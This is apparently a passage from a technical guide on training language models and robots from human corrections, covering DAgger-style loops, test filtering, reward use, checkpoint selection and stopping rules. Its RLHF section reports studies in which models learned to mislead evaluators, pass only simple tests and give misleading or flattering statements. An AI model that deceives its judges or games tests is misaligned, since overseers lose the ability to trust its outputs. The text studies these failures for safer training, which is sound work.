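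*ROVE* (2026) addresses this weakness in humanoid robots, which are hard to control remotely. In the first moments after taking over, even skilled operators hesitate or pull the robot's hands back. *ROVE* splits each intervention into this adjustment period and the recovery that follows, and places a large penalty at the boundary between them. Its value function gives extra weight to outcomes better than predicted, so it estimates what a good recovery could achieve from a state instead of averaging over clumsy ones. Over three rounds, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copies the interventions, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained on demonstrations alone.

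An engineer who takes over from a coding agent also needs time to adjust, and may spend the first few turns rereading files the agent has already read. Training on those turns would teach the agent to do the same, so a team should consider leaving them out.

*BEE* (2026) uses a model to predict how a person would correct a robot's proposed movement and how much such corrections vary in each direction. The robot follows the corrections closely where they agree and has more freedom where they differ. It succeeded in 91.2% of tests on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement learning methods. The method suits random errors, but it would follow shared mistakes most closely, because editors who always wrongly write the 6th are perfectly consistent.

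### Using tests as a filter

For a language model, the simplest way to combine corrections with outcomes is to discard corrections that fail a test, as Lauffer and colleagues did with coding agents. A model trained this way can do slightly better than its corrector. Suppose the engineer at turn 30 writes the script 80% of the time and makes the direct edit 20% of the time. If the script succeeds 50% of the time and the edit 70%, the engineer fixes the bug in 54% of attempts. Among the successful attempts, 26% used the edit (0.14/0.54). A model that copies only the successful attempts will make the edit 26% of the time, and it would succeed 55.2% of the time if the engineer finished its work. A model trained with AggreVaTe would make the edit every time and succeed 70% of the time.

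Filtering gains so little because it discards the information in the failures. *ROVE* also beat a version that copied only selected data, and the paper attributes this partly to ROVE's use of negative examples.

The value of a correction is easier to measure in text, because a developer can restore any earlier state exactly. The team can run the model 46 times from the engineer's action and 46 times from the model's own, then compare how often the tests pass. This takes none of the engineer's time, and it measures whether the correction helps the model that has to finish the work. As in LOLS, the team could add a few human completions to find actions that are promising but still too difficult for the model.

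### Corrections first, reward later

Reinforcement learning on outcomes needs some successes to learn from, and corrections can supply them. In Li and colleagues' study, DAgger raised the larger student's success rate from 7.7% to 29.8%. If all bugs were equally hard, that improvement would raise the share of GRPO's eight-attempt groups containing both successes and failures from 47% to 94%. The study started each method from the same model, so it doesn't show how well GRPO would work after DAgger.

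*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) applies this order to language models. Its algorithm, D²LOLS, first trains with a version of AggreVaTe, then switches to a reinforcement learning method that uses only the learner's own completions. LOLS mixes the two throughout, which causes theoretical problems, according to the paper. Q-OIL makes a similar transition gradually as its bonus fades.

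Switching from filtering to reinforcement learning makes the quality of the tests more important. A filter tests only corrections that people wrote in good faith, while reinforcement learning searches for any output that passes, including wrong ones that no person would write. A test good enough to filter corrections may therefore be too weak to use as a reward. If a team has only the editors' opinions, reinforcement learning will optimize for them. Ye and colleagues found that optimizing too freely against unreliable comparisons made models worse.

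When a team can't reliably check a whole task, it can still use outcomes for the parts it can verify. A program can check that every name and amount in a summary also appears in the transcript, and the team can use callbacks to check a sample of the dates. The editor still has to judge whether the summary mentions what matters most to the customer, and training on that judgment won't reliably make the model better at it than the editor.

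### If the reward is reliable, why use a corrector?

Given a trusted reward, reinforcement learning could in principle find a better policy without any corrections, and some of the evidence supports this. In one of Physical Intelligence's tests, a robot folded a shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts, without any corrections during training. Amin and colleagues don't report how much corrections contributed to the box-assembly result, so corrections may have mattered less there than outcomes did. Even the simulated labelers in Jiang and colleagues' Atari tests had learned from the game's reward alone.

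However, learning from reward alone can take far longer. The simulated labeler for Seaquest needed 4.6 million game steps, while the agent that also learned from people's corrections needed 0.1 million. A game step takes little time, but a coding agent's attempt can take many minutes. A weak agent may not find a working fix for a hard bug even in thousands of attempts, but a single correction can show it one.

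Most rewards also measure only part of what people want. Unit tests can confirm that a patch works without showing whether another engineer could maintain it. A team gains less from further corrections as the reward covers more of the task and the model succeeds more often. Once those gains are small, the engineer's time is probably better spent writing new tests and checking outputs that pass the old ones.

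## Repeating the loop and detecting when it stops helping

Each round of corrections changes which mistakes the model makes. The first round usually brings a large gain. In later rounds the model's faults are fewer and subtler, and eventually the correctors may do as much harm as good. A team therefore has to check in every round whether the corrections are still better than the outputs they replace.

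### One round from start to finish

For the phone summaries, a round might go like this:

1. Run the current model on new calls and save its summaries exactly as it wrote them.
2. Mix in outputs with known answers and give everything to the correctors. The wrong ones should be the current model's own errors, because errors from an earlier round may be easier to find.
3. Calculate the fix rate f and the break rate b from the planted outputs. Have an expert check a random sample of the rest, including summaries that nobody changed.
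4. If the corrections pass this audit, train a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) on them.
5. Test the new checkpoint and all earlier ones on calls that the correctors have never seen.

The audit comes before training because discarding a bad batch is much easier than undoing its effect on the model.

Someone should write the test answers in step 5 without seeing a model's draft. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured the effect of starting from a draft. Five MIT students with months of practice marked the grammatical structure of 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student worked from scratch and a second reviewed the result, while two others each corrected the output of a different parsing program. This produced three answer keys. The table shows the percentage of words for which each program found both the right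 parent word and the right grammatical label.

| Answer key | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two programs scored equally well against the independent key, but each scored six or seven points higher against a key made by correcting its own output. Each also scored two or three points higher against a key made by correcting the other program's output. Some of these gains may come from cases with two acceptable answers. But when the independent key disagreed with a corrected one, judges who didn't know the source preferred the independent answer about 60% of the time. A team that tests its model against corrected model output will therefore overestimate how good the model is, even if the output came from a different model.

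### Why the last checkpoint may not be the best

DAgger guarantees that at least one policy in the series does well, but it may not be the last one. In *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, Cheng and Boots (2018) construct a task in which every label is right but each new policy is worse than the one before.

The learner picks a number x and uses it for two moves. The first move takes it to position 10x, and the second should equal that position. x = 0 would be perfect, but suppose the learner starts with x = 1. It reaches position 10, so the corrector's label is 10, and the learner switches to x = 10. That takes it to position 100, where the label is 100. The learner then sets x to the average of the two labels, 55, and reaches position 550. The average of all three labels is now 220. Each label is right for the position where the corrector gave it, but the learner's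 next x takes it to a different position.

If the first move led to position 0.5x instead, the series would run 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.31 and approach 0. The multiplier is a case of a more general ratio, θ, which compares how strongly a change in the policy alters the training problem with how sharply the loss penalizes a poor fit. When θ is below 1, the policies converge, and after N rounds the last policy's excess error is at most proportional to N^(2θ − 2). Halving this bound takes twice as many rounds at θ = 0.5 and 32 times as many at θ = 0.9. When θ is above 1, the series can diverge.

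Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, explain why good average performance is weak evidence about the current policy. The pooled data may include many situations that only early, bad policies reached. A driving policy can do well on the pooled data because it follows lanes well, but still be bad at avoiding the collisions it now faces. They therefore measure *dynamic regret*, which compares each policy with the best possible policy for the states that policy reaches itself. If θ is below 1, DAgger's average dynamic regret shrinks to zero.

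Both analyses assume smooth, strongly convex losses, and nobody can calculate θ for a language model. But a team can see whether test scores rise and fall from round to round, and it can keep every checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score introduces a small upward bias in that score. On 400 test items, a model that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the scores of five equally good checkpoints varied independently, the best would look about 1.7 points better than it is. Testing all five on the same items reduces this bias, and a second test set, used only for the chosen checkpoint, removes it.

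### What to carry into the next round

DAgger keeps all old corrections. Li and colleagues appear to have instead trained on each new batch alone, making three passes over it. The theory slightly favors keeping old data. Lee and colleagues prove that DAgger converges when θ is below 1, but their result for a single update on only the newest data requires θ to be below a threshold of at most one half.

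When correctors are fallible, keeping old data can also make the model less accurate. Suppose the corrected outputs are 85% right after the first round and 89% right after the second. A model that reproduces an equal mixture of the two is right 87% of the time, two points less than if it reproduced only the second round. To check the old corrections, the team can run the new model on the old tasks and have an expert judge a sample of the cases where its output differs from the correction. If the new model is usually right, the old corrections should get less weight. Iterative label refinement makes similar comparisons without an expert.

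Another choice is how quickly to give the learner control. Letting the corrector take a fixed share of turns can stabilize training, but in Cheng and Boots' bound this helps only through attempts in which the corrector happens to take every turn. If θ is 1.1 and the task has 30 turns, the corrector must take more than 92% of turns to bring the ratio below 1. Adding the corrector's own demonstrations to the training loss works much better in theory. Giving them weight λ relative to the corrections reduces θ to θ/(1 + λ), so in this example a weight just above 0.1 is enough. This is another reason to keep some demonstrations in the mixture, besides the good results Lauffer and colleagues got from doing so.

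In Li and colleagues' takeover variant, the student's share of each attempt grew over the rounds. Human correctors could follow a similar schedule, taking over early at first and waiting longer in later rounds. The team should lengthen the wait more slowly if the audit shows that correctors can no longer rescue most attempts.

### How the corrector's errors change

If the fix rate f and the break rate b stay constant and the model reproduces the corrected data exactly, its accuracy settles at f/(f + b), where fixes and breaks cancel out. Each round multiplies the distance from that point by 1 − f − b. With f = 0.70 and b = 0.05, accuracy settles at 93.3%, and each round shrinks the remaining distance to a quarter. A model that starts at 60% reaches 85%, 91.3% and 92.8% in the first three rounds. If f is 0.40 and b is unchanged, accuracy settles at 88.9%.

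*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* tested this formula on language models that answered the same questions over five rounds. The rates from a single round predicted the later accuracies well, and changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy. But those models revised their answers without training between rounds. When a team trains on corrections, the easy errors disappear from the next batch, so the fix rate should fall.

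In Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions figures, participants caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about what to count. Suppose that half of a model's errors are wrong digits, a quarter come from the wrong row or column and a quarter break a rule. At those rates, editors catch 68% of the errors in the first round. If training removes exactly the kinds of cases they caught, more than half of the remaining errors break a rule, and editors catch 54% in the second round. They catch 41% in the third round and 34% in the fourth.

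There is no similar reason for the break rate to fall. One correct figure in the study looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two accounting methods, and only 21% of participants accepted it. A better model may produce more correct answers that look wrong, because it gets more of the difficult cases right.

The following example rounds the fix rates to 70%, 55%, 40% and 35%, and keeps the break rate at 5%. The model starts at 60% and reproduces each round's corrected data.

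| Round | Fix rate | Repaired per 10,000 outputs | Broken per 10,000 outputs | Accuracy afterwards | Steady state at these rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 2,800 | 300 | 85.0% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 55% | 825 | 425 | 89.0% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 40% | 440 | 445 | 88.95% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 35% | 387 | 445 | 88.4% | 87.5% |

Correction stops helping in round 3, when the model's accuracy passes the steady state for that round's rates. The share of the editors' changes that do harm rises from 10% in round 1 to 53% in round 4. Over the same rounds, the share of outputs they change falls from 31% to 8%, which a manager could easily take as a sign that the model is nearly perfect.

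A real model may do better than the figures in the table if the editors break answers through random slips, but not if they all break the same kind of answer.

The new errors can also be harder to notice. Before training, 48% of attempts by Li and colleagues' smaller student ended without a patch, so a reviewer could see at once that they had failed. After DAgger, only 2% ended without one. The student fixed far more bugs, but the share of attempts that ended in a wrong patch rose from 41% to 71%, and someone has to read or test each of those patches to find the error.

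### When people become worse at judging the model

The decline so far comes only from easy errors disappearing. Training can also make the remaining errors more convincing if it rewards whatever people approve. The usual way to reward approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a separate model to predict people's ratings and then trains the language model to get high predicted ratings.

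*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small models of the time. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. After the model was trained using RLHF with a reward designed for this task, evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%, while the model's accuracy barely changed. In a programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each program. After training, the share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14 percentage points, although hardly any more were correct, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31% to 46%.

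Later work casts doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never received the stories, so the language model could improve its score only by sounding better. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation.

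People became worse at judging those outputs, but the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. It does show a situation that correction loops should avoid, where neither the model nor its judge has the information needed to recognize a right answer. For example, an editor who reviews summaries of phone calls without the recordings can only judge whether they sound plausible.

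Other results suggest the risk isn't limited to faulty training code. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top rating to more than 80%. On a marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *RLHS* (2025) has people or models judge an answer after seeing a simulation of its consequences. On tests for invented facts and for telling users what they want to hear, a model trained on these judgments did better than one trained with RLHF. A team could similarly return some summaries to the editors after the refund has gone through or the customer has complained.

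This risk is smaller for a model that only copies edited answers than for one trained to minimize edits or interventions, because that training rewards errors that editors miss.

People may also come to rely on a model too much. In Beck and colleagues' study, participants with a more favorable view of AI accepted more wrong figures. Skeptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. People who first saw three wrong suggestions were not noticeably more careful with the next seven than people who first saw three correct ones. Three suggestions are far fewer than an editor sees in months of work, but a team shouldn't assume that editors will adjust their attention to the model's current error rate.

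The study also gives mixed support for having one person flag errors and another repair them. Participants who did both missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures. They were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%), although the difference disappeared in a more detailed analysis. More than half of the figures in this comparison were wrong. A lower break rate matters much more when the model is right 90% of the time, so splitting the work probably suits early rounds better than late ones.

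### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Measurement that reveals it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Correctors agree more often, but audited accuracy falls. | An expert checks random outputs that the correctors accepted, using evidence they didn't have. | Stop treating acceptance as approval. Find the shared error and correct all similar cases together. |
| Edits become fewer and shorter. | Fix and break rates on planted outputs from the current model. | Continue if the fix rate holds up and the gain is still positive. Otherwise, give correctors more time or bring in people with other expertise. |
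| The same phrases appear in many corrections. | Count phrases of several words by corrector and by round, and compare them with the model's drafts. | Ask for the smallest edit that fixes the fault, and limit near-identical examples in training. |
| The model gets worse at tasks that nobody corrects. | A fixed set of tests on other skills after every round. | Return to the earlier checkpoint and retrain with examples of those skills mixed in. |
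| Scores swing from round to round. | Test all checkpoints on the same unseen items. | Add demonstrations, give the corrector more control, and release the best checkpoint. |

The model quickly learns phrases that editors repeat. If editors often write "The customer reached out regarding", the next model will write it too, and the editors will leave it alone. Edits then shrink and agreement rises, although the summaries are no more accurate. The phrases may also come from an AI tool that the editors use, in which case several corrections that look independent have the same source.

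Lost skills are easy to overlook when all the tests resemble the training tasks. Li and colleagues tested their student models only on software bugs, so their results don't show whether training made them worse at anything else.

### When to stop

A rule that stops only after correction has clearly done harm would stop far too late. In round 4 of the example, accuracy falls by about 0.6 points. With 200 wrong and 400 right planted outputs, the standard error of the estimated change is about one point. The team would need nearly 8,000 planted outputs for the loss to equal two standard errors. It should therefore require evidence of a gain before each round of training:

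1. Measure the current model's accuracy p on unseen items, and f and b on planted outputs.
2. Calculate the expected gain, (1 − p)f − pb, and its 95% confidence interval.
3. Train on the batch if the whole interval is above zero and the expected gain is worth the cost of the round.
4. Otherwise, change the correction process once. For example, send only outputs that a filter flags, or accept a change only when two of three editors make it independently. Audit the new process on fresh outputs.
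5. If it fails too, stop and release the checkpoint that did best on the unseen items, provided that it has kept its other skills.

In the example, the interval in round 2 runs from a gain of 1.9 points to a gain of 6.1, so the team trains on that batch. In round 3, it runs from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 2.0, so the team doesn't train on that batch, and the model stays at 89%. These intervals treat p as known and the outputs as independent, so real intervals will be somewhat wider.

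The audit measures the quality of the corrections, which only partly predicts the effect of training on them. The team should therefore also stop if two consecutive rounds pass the audit but do not improve results on the unseen items. If repairs and breaks differ greatly in how much harm they prevent or cause, the team should weight them by that harm in step 2.

After stopping, the team still needs to check a small random sample of outputs regularly. If customers start calling about a new product, or the company replaces the underlying model, the old values of p, f and b no longer apply. Correction may then be worthwhile again, and the team can test this with a new set of planted outputs.
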